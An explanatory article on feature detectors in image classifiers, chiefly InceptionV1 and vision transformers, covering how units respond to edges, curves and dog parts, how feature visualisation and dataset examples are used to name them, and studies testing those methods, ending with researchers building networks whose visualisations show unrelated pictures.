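# Feature detectors in image classifiers: the visual patterns that units respond to, and the features that have no name

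## What is a feature detector in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and outputs the name of a category, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using numbers called weights that are learned from example photographs. Between the pixels and the category scores, a typical classifier computes millions of intermediate numbers. Some of these track things that a person would recognise. One rises when the photograph contains a curve at a certain angle, another when it contains a floppy ear. Researchers call the part of the network that produces such a number a feature detector. Feature detectors form during training without anyone specifying them, since the training photographs are labelled only with category names. Researchers disagree about how literally to take a phrase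 like "floppy ear detector".

### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, a greyscale photograph is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, ranging for example from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour photograph is three such grids. The classifier passes the grids through a series of layers, and each layer computes new grids from the previous layer's grids. The last layer produces one score per category, and the classifier's answer is the category with the highest score.

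In a convolutional network, the classic design, filters do most of this work. A filter is a small table of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the grid, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have three rows of (−1, 0, 1). On a patch whose rows are all (0, 0, 1), dark except for a bright right-hand column, each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the sum is 3. On a uniform patch of any brightness, the left column cancels the right and the sum is 0. On the mirror image of the first patch, with rows of (1, 0, 0), the sum is −3. The filter therefore detects a vertical edge with its dark side on the left.

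Many networks then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The −3 becomes 0. Without a step like this, a stack of filters would be equivalent to one large weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing.

The filter slides across the whole image with the same weights. Over a strip whose rows are all (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), it gives 0, 3, 3, 0, which is zero in the flat dark and bright parts and positive around the boundary between them. The grid of outputs is an activation map, and each number in it is an activation. A unit is one channel of a layer, meaning one filter and the map it produces. Papers also call it a neuron or a filter. Treating each channel as a unit is a convention. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) note in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision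 Models* that researchers often do this for convolutional layers, and commonly suppose that a channel's activation marks the presence of some feature of the input.

Different inputs can produce the same activation, so people need to be careful when they read a high activation as a sign that the pattern is present. With the toy filter, a lone white pixel in the middle of the right-hand column gives an activation of 1, and so does a faint vertical edge whose right-hand column has a brightness of one third. Nobody could tell the two apart from the activation alone. In a real unit with hundreds of weights, far more inputs can produce the same activation.

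Deeper layers repeat the same arithmetic with activation maps in place of pixels. A filter in the second layer spans all the maps of the first, so it can combine a vertical edge with a horizontal one and respond to a corner. It also draws on a larger region of the image. The region that can affect a unit's activation at one position is called the unit's receptive field. The edge filter's receptive field is 3×3 pixels, and a second 3×3 filter stacked on top of it has one of 5×5. Pooling steps, which shrink a map by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small neighbourhood, widen the receptive fields of later units further. First-layer units can respond only to small, local patterns, so a detector for a whole dog's head has to be in a deeper layer.

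### Training and the labels

The weights start out random. For each training photograph, the network computes its scores, a formula measures how far they are from the correct category name (the class label), and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. This repeats over a very large number of photographs. The formula compares only the final output with the class label, so it doesn't specify what any unit in the middle of the network should respond to. If an ear detector appears, it is presumably because responding to ears helped the network get the breeds right.

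The photographs usually come from ImageNet, a collection whose categories follow WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet had more than 76,000 citations by November 2024, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Work on feature detectors mostly uses a subset fixed in 2012 by the organisers of an annual recognition contest. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), this subset has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories, with 732 to 1,300 photographs per category and one label per photograph. The categories range from "abacus" to "volcano", and 120 of them are breeds of dog. The organisers added 90 of the breed categories in 2012 to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. Training a network to separate a Siberian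 husky from an Eskimo dog strongly favours representing the details of dogs, so the large number of dog detectors found by researchers reflects this choice of categories at least as much as anything general about vision.

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is the network that researchers have studied most closely. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) built it for the 2014 contest and described it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. Seven copies working together won the classification task, with the right label missing from their top five guesses on 6.67% of the test photographs. The network takes an image of 224×224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights. It starts with a few ordinary convolutions, followed by nine "Inception modules". Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side, together with a pooling path, and stacks the resulting maps. The first module, 3a, produces 256 maps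 of 28×28 positions, and the last, 5b, produces 1,024 maps of 7×7. Deeper layers thus detect more patterns but locate them less precisely. The nine modules have 5,488 units in total, by the paper's channel counts, compared with 1,000 class labels. The network then averages each of the last 1,024 maps to a single number and computes the class scores as weighted sums of those numbers. Later papers refer to the modules by name, so "mixed3b" is module 3b and "4e:55" is unit 55 of module 4e.

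Szegedy and colleagues worried that InceptionV1's error signal would fade on its way back through so many layers, so during training they attached two small extra classifiers to modules 4a and 4d and added their errors to the total with a weight of 0.3. They discarded both classifiers after training. The middle of the network therefore received a more direct error signal than the end-to-end account above suggests, but that signal was still based on the same 1,000 labels, none of which was for ears.

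InceptionV1 is a small image classifier from 2014. Zimmermann and colleagues list it at 6.8 million parameters, compared with 89 million for the largest classifier in their comparison. They note that research on synthesising images to activate a unit has historically focused on InceptionV1. Many findings about feature detectors are therefore primarily findings about this one network.

Newer classifiers often use a different design, the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the image into square patches (a 224×224 image yields 196 patches of 16×16 pixels) and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers alternate between self-attention, which mixes information among all the patches, and a small network that processes each patch separately. The receptive fields of convolutional units grow gradually with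 depth, whereas a vision transformer's first attention layer can already combine information from across the whole image. The small networks also use a smooth function called GELU instead of ReLU, so activations can dip slightly below zero. Zimmermann and colleagues took the vision transformer units they studied from the layers that process each patch separately.

### Features, directions and detectors

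A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve. Often a single unit represents it, but sometimes a weighted combination of the units in one layer does. Such a combination is called a direction, and a single unit is the special case where all the weight is on that unit. For example, a second unit could have the mirror image of the edge filter, with rows (1, 0, −1). After ReLU, the first unit responds only to edges that are dark on the left, and the second only to edges that are dark on the right. The sum of their outputs is 3 for either kind of edge and 0 for a uniform patch, so the direction "first unit plus second unit" represents a vertical edge regardless of which side is dark.

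These terms owe much to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on InceptionV1 from a group then at OpenAI. Its glossary uses "feature" more loosely, for any single number that depends on the input. A "meaningful feature" is one that genuinely responds to "an articulable property of the input", even if the response is noisy. Under that definition, a unit that faithfully tracked a property nobody can put into words would not qualify. It is better at this stage to drop that requirement and define a feature detector as a unit or direction whose activation reliably tracks one visual pattern, with or without a name. Some units fail even this test because they respond to several unrelated things.

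Discussions of detectors often confuse the pattern, the name and the class label. The pattern is whatever arrangement of pixels raises the unit's activation. The weights determine it, whether or not anyone has examined the unit. The name is a researcher's summary, made after inspecting examples, and it can be wrong or imprecise. "Vertical edge detector" is a fair name for the toy filter, but the filter does not respond to half of all vertical edges and responds weakly to isolated bright dots. The class label is one of the 1,000 categories the network can assign to an image.

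The difference between a feature and a label is easy to see with a floppy-ear unit, because "beagle" and "basset" are labels but "floppy ear" is not. The list that Russakovsky and colleagues print does include "ear" and "muzzle", but they refer to an ear of corn and the device that stops a dog from biting. The difference is harder to see with wheels, because "car wheel" is a label. Even so, a wheel unit in a middle layer is different from the "car wheel" score at the end. The unit can respond to every wheel in a photograph whose correct label is "ambulance" or "tow truck".

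### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a detector is older than these networks and comes from the study of animal brains. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, reported recordings from individual cells in the part of a cat's brain where visual signals first reach the cortex. According to *The life of the cortical column*, the cells did not respond at first when the two researchers showed the cat light and dark spots. Then one day in 1958 they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument, and a cell went off "like a machine gun". The edge of the slide had cast a thin straight shadow on the retina, and the cell was responding to a line at that angle rather than to the dot.

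The cells that Hubel and Wiesel called simple closely resemble the toy filter. According to *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*, they found that light excites these cells in some regions and inhibits them in others, and that the two effects balance under diffuse light. A filter whose weights add up to zero behaves the same way. *An adaptable neuromorphic model of orientation selectivity based on floating gate dynamics* describes their view that cells at one level of the visual system build their receptive fields from inputs from the level below, much as stacked convolutional layers do. Units in a classifier are easier to study than cells. A physiologist of the 1950s could spend hours on a single cell, while anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can read every activation for any photograph and change the weights.

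### Whether the detectors are real

Despite this access, researchers disagree about whether networks contain meaningful features at all, according to Olah and colleagues. Many considered the existence of meaningful units almost too obvious to discuss, and standard descriptions of deep learning include a hierarchy of features from edges to parts to objects. Many others were deeply sceptical. They thought that earlier reports of units tracking real objects were mistaken, that networks rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns people cannot perceive, or that the features people can interpret matter less than the ones they cannot. The disagreement was sharpest over the deeper layers. Hardly anyone doubts that edge detectors exist, but many doubted detectors for ears, cars and faces, with curve detectors somewhere in between.

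Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they take a side in this dispute. They offer the speculative claim that the typical unit, or failing that some other direction, is understandable, though often only after a period of confusion. They base this on thousands of hours spent examining individual units. This is serious evidence that understandable units exist, but weaker evidence about the typical unit, because it consists largely of one group's experience with one network, and the essay gives detailed arguments for a handful of examples and no count over a random sample.

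Part of the disagreement, as the essay also observes, arises because people lack a clear way to state the difference between an object detector and a detector for a texture that nearly always accompanies the object. Photographs of dogs nearly always show fur, so a unit that responded only to fur would look very much like a dog detector until someone tested it on a picture of a fur coat. Knowing what a unit responds to also doesn't establish whether the unit matters to the classifier's output. A unit could respond to floppy ears in every photograph tested and still contribute almost nothing to the answer "basset".

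## Which visual patterns do the units respond to?

Most of what researchers can say about individual units comes from two surveys of InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization*, published by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert in 2017, has an appendix that shows every unit in the nine Inception modules and comments on each module. In 2020 Olah and collaborators at OpenAI grouped the units of the first five layers by the pattern each one responds to, as described in Dynamically Typed's newsletter article *Distill*. Those layers are the three ordinary convolutions at the start of the network and modules 3a and 3b, with 1,056 units in total. In both surveys the researchers inspected images synthesised to activate a unit and photographs that activated it strongly.

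### Edges, lines and curves

The first layer has 64 units, and 85% of them fall into two groups, according to Dynamically Typed. One group consists of Gabor filters, which are smoother versions of the toy edge filter, with stripes of positive and negative weights at some angle. Units in the other group respond to a contrast between two colours, such as blue beside yellow. The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite signs, like the toy filter and its mirror image. Some units in the second layer add the two members of a pair together, so they respond to an edge at a given angle whichever side is dark, and they tolerate small shifts in its position. Some cells in the visual cortex behave similarly.

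In the third layer, about a quarter of the 192 units respond to a single longer line. Others respond to small curves or corners, and exactly one responds to a tiny circle. None is very strict. A line unit still activates moderately when a small curve touches the place where the line should be.

Units in module 3a respond to a much wider range of patterns. Some respond to curves, some to small circles and eyes, and some to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and coarse detail on the other. A few respond to the absence of colour, which could help the network recognise black-and-white photographs. Others are called triangle units, but the name may be too specific, because later layers seem to use them mostly as a sign that several edges are present, or as one of many clues to an object's outline.

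By module 3b the researchers needed over a dozen groups to sort the units. Boundary units respond where one object ends and another begins, whether the change is in colour or texture. Other units respond to spirals, S-shapes, fur that parts like hair on a head, and, crudely, very small heads. The researchers found no simple description for many other units, which seem to be early steps towards detecting some animal body part but still respond to many other things.

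The researchers thought some of the groups in this catalogue were probably real divisions in the network, but they called others categories of convenience, or groupings in which they had little confidence. They studied a few units in great depth and spent only a few minutes on many others.

### Families of units

Many of the groups are families, which Olah and colleagues define as sets of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. The features often differ in orientation, and sometimes in colour.

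A convolutional network needs families of filters for the same pattern at different angles because its design accounts for changes in position but not rotation. Each filter slides across the whole image, so a single curve filter covers every position. But weights that give a high sum on an arc bulging upwards give a low sum on an arc bulging to the left, so the network has to learn a separate filter for the second arc.

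The best-known family is the set of curve units in module 3b, which respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels. When Olah and colleagues rotated a photograph that activated one of these units, its activation faded and the unit for the next orientation began to respond. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah et al., 2020) showed that networks learn such transformed copies of a feature without anyone designing them, and that symmetric weights connect the copies. Equivariance means that a change to the image produces a matching, predictable change in which units respond.

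Families also make the names more believable. Someone who looks at enough units might convince themselves that one is a curve detector, but they would be unlikely to find a whole set at regularly spaced angles by chance.

The curve units leave gaps in the orientations they cover, although Olah and colleagues wrote that together they cover all of them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports an analysis with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than a single unit. Some entries responded to artificial curves at angles in the gaps between the units. A catalogue that lists only units will therefore miss some curve detectors.

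### Objects and their parts

The patterns become noticeably more complex after the pooling step between modules 3b and 4a. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* has captions for four examples in each module from 4a to 5a.

| Module | Units | Captioned examples |
|---|---|---|
| 4a | 512 | bookshelves; dog eyes; text and rivets; birds |
| 4b | 512 | architecture; fluffy rope; trees; billiard balls |
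| 4c | 512 | palm trees; wheels; dogs on leashes; houses |
| 4d | 528 | dog snouts; primates; snake heads; restaurant dishes |
| 4e | 832 | turtle shells; ice cream and bread; cat fur; sombreros |
| 5a | 832 | candles; balls; brass instruments; traffic lights |
| 5b | 1,024 | none |

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recommend module 4c as the most rewarding to explore, and mention that it has many wheel detectors. In 4d they began to find units that respond to several unrelated things. In 4e many units distinguish between particular animal species, while others still respond to textures, but more elaborate ones, such as the surface of bread or cauliflower. In 5a the synthesised images become harder to read, even though the units often respond to quite specific things.

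In 5b the synthesised images are mostly "nonsensical collages", and the units no longer seem to match meaningful ideas. Although 5b is the last module before the class scores, no class needs a unit of its own, because each score draws on all 1,024 units and the information about classes can be spread across the layer. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) cites earlier work that found interpretable features in 5b with a sparse autoencoder, which suggests that the features in this layer are combinations of units rather than single units.

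The captions cover 24 of the 3,728 units in modules 4a to 5a, less than 1%. They show that the middle of the network has units that look like snout and wheel detectors. Because the 24 units are illustrations rather than a random sample, we can't use them to estimate what share of the units are like that.

Bozoukov also applied sparse autoencoders to modules 4a to 4e. In 4b and 4c he found features for animals that face left or right, and for animals on the left or right side of the picture. In 4d and 4e he found features for particular species and dog breeds. His short, preliminary paper gives examples rather than a full inventory. To save computing time, he trained each autoencoder on only the ten positions in each photograph with the strongest overall activations. Most positions show background, so his examples probably understate how much of the network responds to backgrounds.

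### Why there are so many dogs

Almost every layer described here has units that respond to dog-related patterns: fur in 3b, eyes in 4a, leashes in 4c and snouts in 4d. Olah and colleagues also describe units for dog heads facing left or right, and a later unit that responds to a dog's head in any pose. They find the prevalence of dog units unsurprising because so many of the classes are dogs.

A dog's ears are good evidence of its breed, even though they are not labelled. Beagles, bassets and Labradors have floppy ears, and huskies have upright ones. Muzzle shape divides the breeds differently, so a network that represents both ears and muzzles can rule out many more breeds than it could with either alone. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) gives an example in which detecting a floppy ear raises the probability that the network assigns to "Labrador retriever"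 or "beagle".

Units probably also detect parts such as floppy ears because many classes share them. A detector useful only for beagles could learn from at most 1,300 training photographs. The 120 dog breeds together have between 88,000 and 156,000 photographs, and a floppy-ear detector can learn from every one that shows an ear, whether floppy or upright. Parts shared by many classes therefore get a much stronger training signal than the details of any one class.

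In an earlier network, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), the strongest feature in the fifth layer for one photograph of a pomeranian responded to the dog's face. When the researchers covered the face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. If a ball in the picture stayed visible, the network classified the picture as "tennis ball" instead.

This account of the dog units is persuasive, but it is inferred from the list of classes. Olah and colleagues present it as the natural explanation without testing it in an experiment. The surveys also give no count of dog units in the later modules to compare with the share of dog classes.

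### Patterns that fit no everyday word

The captions are broader than the patterns the units respond to. The "dog snouts" unit in module 4d responds to one particular kind of snout, which has no common English name. Another unit, in 3b, appears to respond to whiskers that point left.

Other units respond to broader patterns, or to patterns that don't match any single word. The "trees" unit in 4b responds to trees in front of sky and ground, which is closer to a type of scene than to an object. One unit in 4c responds only to dogs on leashes, so its pattern includes a dog, a leash and perhaps their usual arrangement in photographs.

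Module 4e has a more awkward case, a unit that responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes. *Feature Visualization* treats it as responding to more than one concept, but notes that such concepts usually look alike. One could equally say that it responds to a single pattern, a wide round dish with something sticking up in the middle, for which people have two words. The number of patterns counted for a unit therefore depends partly on the words people use for them. The turtle-shell unit in the same module also responds to fretted instruments such as guitars, perhaps because both have a surface divided up by lines, but that is a guess.

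### Other networks, including vision transformers

Both surveys cover the same network, and the same small group of researchers designed the methods, inspected the images and chose the names. So findings from other networks are valuable even when they are less detailed.

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in three other convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), though they say their evidence that the same features recur across networks is anecdotal. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) describes units in the VGG-M network that respond to dog faces, human faces, cars and flowers, and reports that some units were not clearly tuned to any recognisable shape.

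Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) carried out the first broad survey of this kind for vision transformers in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, synthesising images for units in 38 models. They worked mostly with ViT-B/16, which has 12 blocks and represents each image patch as a list of 768 numbers. They first tried the parts of the attention layers that control how information passes between patches, but the images were mostly fine-grained noise. Each block also has a small network that processes patches separately, expanding the 768 numbers to 3,072 before shrinking them again, and units in this expanded layer gave readable images. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that 768 numbers are too few for the features the network has to store, so each number mixes several features, while 3,072 leave room to keep them separate. They chose this layer because its images were readable, so their catalogue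 describes the most legible part of the transformer.

Within that part, the order of patterns resembles InceptionV1's, with edges and textures first, then parts, then whole objects. One unit in the fifth layer responds to gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, it was active on the gravel patches but not on the lizard. This is a little surprising, since nothing in a transformer forces its units to stay local. Only the last layer differed. A shopping-cart unit there was about equally active across the whole image.

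A unit in the sixth layer responds to grass together with snow. In a photograph of a wolf, it was active on the background but not on the wolf. Backgrounds carry information about the class label. Ghiasi and colleagues masked out the rectangle around the labelled object and measured how often the correct class was still among the network's top five guesses. On their normalised scale, ViT-B/16 scored 31.6%, compared with 18.7% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Background units may therefore be more useful in transformers, although the test measured whole networks rather than the contribution of individual units.

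The largest catalogue for transformers comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of ViT-B/16 and annotated 200 dictionary entries per layer by hand. They did the same for two networks trained without class labels, with similar results, for a total of about 6,600 entries. These entries are directions rather than single units. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 students with no background in the field judged the entries easier to interpret than single units in every layer.

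Some of the entries resemble features known from InceptionV1. The second layer has a family of curve detectors that together cover all angles, and entries in other layers respond to fur, whiskers and a cat's eye. One entry in the fifth layer responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

Other entries reflect how a transformer divides an image into patches. An entry for L-shaped corners responds only when the corner lies within a single patch. The researchers also found position detectors, which respond to a particular row, column or patch of the image regardless of what it shows. A transformer can represent position because it receives each patch's position along with its contents.

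The units in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some responded to the narrow space between two objects, or to the vanishing point where lines in a scene converge, and people had to work hard to identify these patterns. The researchers cross-checked one another's annotations but acknowledge that the process was subjective and that they will have missed some subtle patterns.

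## How do images reveal what a unit responds to?

A name such as "dog snout unit" starts as someone's interpretation of a few pictures. Researchers get those pictures by searching a collection of photographs, synthesising an image, or drawing the suspected pattern. Each method can mislead, but they tend to do so in different ways, so a name supported by several methods deserves more trust than one based on a single set of pictures.

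### Photographs that activate the unit

To find a unit's dataset examples, researchers run a large set of photographs through the network and sort them by the highest value in the unit's activation map. They then crop each photograph to the receptive field at the position of that value. Papers usually show the top few crops. Some researchers rank photographs by the average over the whole map instead, which favours photographs where the pattern appears many times.

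Dataset examples show how the unit behaves on the kind of image the network was trained to classify. They also vary naturally, and anyone can look further down the ranking at photographs that activate the unit only moderately.

Photographs can mislead because each contains many things. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379, one of the curve units in InceptionV1, show clocks. Someone who looked only at those could reasonably call the unit a clock detector. Cadena (2018) points out in *Diverse feature visualizations of early layers of CNNs* that it can also be hard to spot what a unit's top photographs share.

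### Synthesising an image

Feature visualisation avoids the collection of photographs altogether. A program searches for the image that solves

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x is an image, a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. "Argmax" means the x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible. Nobody can check every possible image, so the program starts from random noise and improves it in small steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives each step, without the penalty, as x ← x + η ∂a/∂x. The gradient ∂a/∂x lists, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and η is the step size. Training uses the same calculus to change the network's weights, which stay fixed here.

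The toy edge filter, with its three rows of (−1, 0, 1), illustrates the procedure. The starting patch is a uniform mid-grey, with every pixel at 0.5, so the filter's sum is 0. The gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels is the table of weights, so one step of size 0.1 darkens the left column to 0.4 and brightens the right column to 0.6, which raises the sum to 0.6. After five steps the left column is black, the right column is white, and the sum is 3, its maximum. The procedure has produced a vertical edge with its dark side on the left, without being given an edge as a target. The middle column is still grey because the filter ignores it.

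Without a penalty, this procedure fails for a unit several layers deep. According to *Feature Visualization*, it produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that nevertheless activate the unit strongly. The causes are only partly understood, but one seems to be that pooling steps, and filters that skip positions as they slide, leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The images resemble adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports similar artefacts in images synthesised for directions rather than single units, and uses the same 2017 method to deal with them.

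A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. *SALVE* (2025), for example, combines it with a penalty on large pixel values. Penalising total variation suppresses speckle, but also real edges. In the toy example, an edge whose two sides differ in brightness by c has an activation of 3c and a total variation of 3c, so the program maximises 3c(1 − λ). If λ is below 1, it draws the strongest edge it can. If λ is above 1, a blank grey patch scores higher than any edge, so the program draws that instead, and the filter appears to respond to nothing.

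A gentler way to reduce speckle is to randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step. Speckle that activates the unit only when its pixels line up with the filters in a particular way should lose its effect after a small shift, but an ear will still be recognizable. The images in *Feature Visualization* went through 2,560 steps. At each step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Because the rotations are small, the finished image can still show which way a curve faces.

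The 2017 method also stores the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and scales them so that the fine ones don't dominate the early steps. This improves the pictures considerably. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether this change only speeds up the search or also leads to different images.

All these measures are human decisions about what a picture should look like. The first version of the method, in 2009, used almost none, and researchers have steadily added more since. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), for instance, introduced several new penalties to make the images more recognisable. The more natural a synthesised image looks, the harder it is to know how much of its appearance comes from the unit and how much from these measures.

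### A dog head, and something that only looked like one

A synthesised image can help show what unit 409 in module 4b of InceptionV1 responds to. The unit's dataset examples are dog heads. In the slides for the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asks how anyone could tell a dog head detector from a snout detector with a large receptive field, or from a detector for a kind of fur that grows only on dogs' heads. Any photograph of a dog's head also contains the snout and the fur, so more such photographs would not help.

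The synthesised image contained a snout, eyes and fur, arranged roughly as they are on a dog. If the unit responded only to snouts, adding eyes during the optimisation would not have increased its activation. Olah concluded that the unit detects "something more like a dog head".

The cautious wording is appropriate because optimisation adds anything that raises the activation, whether by a lot or a little. If a unit got 90% of its maximum activation from the snout and 10% from the eyes, its synthesised image would still show both, perhaps equally clearly. The image of 4b:409 therefore counts against the simplest version of the snout reading, but it doesn't measure how much each part matters.

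A single synthesised image can be misleading. The one for unit 143 in module 4a contains eyes and downward-curving edges, and looks like the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then synthesised several images at once, adding a term to the formula that favours differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. The images mainly had fur texture in common. The dataset examples broadly supported the idea that the unit responds to this texture, and included a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate it. However, the extra term can introduce irrelevant details, including eyes, because it pushes the images to differ.

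### Drawing the pattern and varying it

Once researchers suspect that a unit responds to a particular pattern, they can draw the pattern, change one property at a time and plot the activation as a tuning curve, a method from research on animal vision. For the toy filter, the property could be the angle of an edge. A vertical edge that is dark on the left gives 3. Rotating it by 45 degrees, so that the rows become (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), gives 2. At 90 degrees the edge is horizontal and the activation is 0, and it stays at 0 up to 180 degrees because ReLU replaces negative sums with 0. The curve shows how selective the filter is for angle, which its dataset examples and synthesised image would not show.

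Artificial drawings also separate things that occur together in photographs, such as a curve and the clock face around it. But researchers can test only the patterns they think of drawing, and an ear is much harder to draw than an arc.

### Seven arguments about curves

The curve units in module 3b have been studied most thoroughly in this way. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves, and the group measured many of the units' responses in a detailed follow-up.

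Images synthesised for these units reliably show curves, even with the added term that rewards variety. The optimisation adds only what raises the activation, so this is evidence that curves cause the response rather than just appearing alongside whatever does.

The dataset examples also show this. Photographs that strongly activate a unit contain curves at the expected angle, while those that moderately activate it tend to contain curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. To check this without bias, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each activated unit 3b:379. The categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. Activation levels differed clearly between the categories, though weak activations were harder to interpret.

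Drawings gave more precise results. Some simple drawn curves raised the units' activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Two straight lines meeting at an angle activated the units less, but the activation rose as the researchers rounded off the corner. Changes in angle or curvature that a person would barely notice sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so the units are less stable than the phrase "curve detector" implies.

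The fourth argument is that as a photograph rotates, one unit's activation falls while a neighbouring unit's rises. Each unit activates most strongly at its preferred angle, and its activation decreases in a bell shape on either side. Units that respond to curves at two different angles partly fill the gaps in the family's coverage of angles.

The remaining arguments come from the weights. The weights leading into a curve unit form a recognisable procedure for detecting curves, and the units in the next layer that take input from it respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes. When the researchers set the weights of a replacement by hand, its responses closely resembled those of the original units.

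Olah and colleagues conclude from the seven arguments together that any other pattern that activates the units must be rare or have a weaker effect. They acknowledge that they can't exclude a rare one, because many small weights leading into the units remain unexplained and no collection of photographs contains everything. Their conclusion is reasonable, though modest given the effort. They expected to spend a week on the ten units in the curve family but spent months on them.

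Few other units have been studied this thoroughly. For a dog head detector, the drawings would have to come from a three-dimensional model of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues suggest this approach, but it takes much more work. In the slides, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units "quite well". For most units, the group's catalogue gives readers a synthesised image and some dataset examples.

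### Can people predict a unit's response from the pictures?

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict what else activates the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using units from across InceptionV1. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine from the opposite extreme of its range, along with two new photographs, one from each end of that range. The participant had to pick the new photograph that strongly activated the unit. The eighteen reference images were synthesised with the 2017 method in some trials and were photographs in others.

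In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Guessing would give 50%. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% for synthesised images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only a single strongly activating image, they scored about 65% with a synthesised one and 73% with a photograph.

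| Reference images | Synthesised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine at each extreme | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine at each extreme | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strongly activating image | about 65% | 73% |

People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than people who weren't. Results were also similar whether the researchers chose units for being easy to interpret or picked them at random, which eases the worry that published visualisations come from unusually clear units.

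One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict the unit's responses, but a weaker one if the aim is to find their cause. Suppose a unit responds to fur, and the reference photographs all show dogs. A participant who wrongly concludes that it detects dogs will still pick the photograph of a dog and get the answer right. Participants can therefore score well with photographs while confusing what causes a unit's response with what merely appears alongside the cause, which is the confusion that synthesised images are meant to resolve.

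The absolute scores are also somewhat inflated. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated a later version of the test but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants' scores should have dropped to 50%, but they were 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently because participants could use the weakly activating images to rule out a candidate. This shortcut can't explain the whole advantage of photographs, because participants also did better with photographs when Borowski and colleagues showed no weakly activating images.

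Their test was also easy by design, because both candidates came from the extremes of the unit's range. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on how useful the pictures are than to an estimate of everyday performance.

### Networks that display the wrong picture

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that a synthesised image can be entirely unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs, by building networks where this happens.

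Their first construction exploits the fact that feature visualisation starts from noise and never passes through anything resembling a photograph. They added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised images. Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is one that responds to doughnuts. With a very large number k, the circuit amounts to a new unit

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

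For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term becomes 0 and A equals F. For a synthesised image, E is 0, so the second term becomes 0 and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but visualising it produces an image of a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1. They could shuffle the visualisations among the units or make them show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.146% to 68.744%, because the added classifier occasionally made mistakes.

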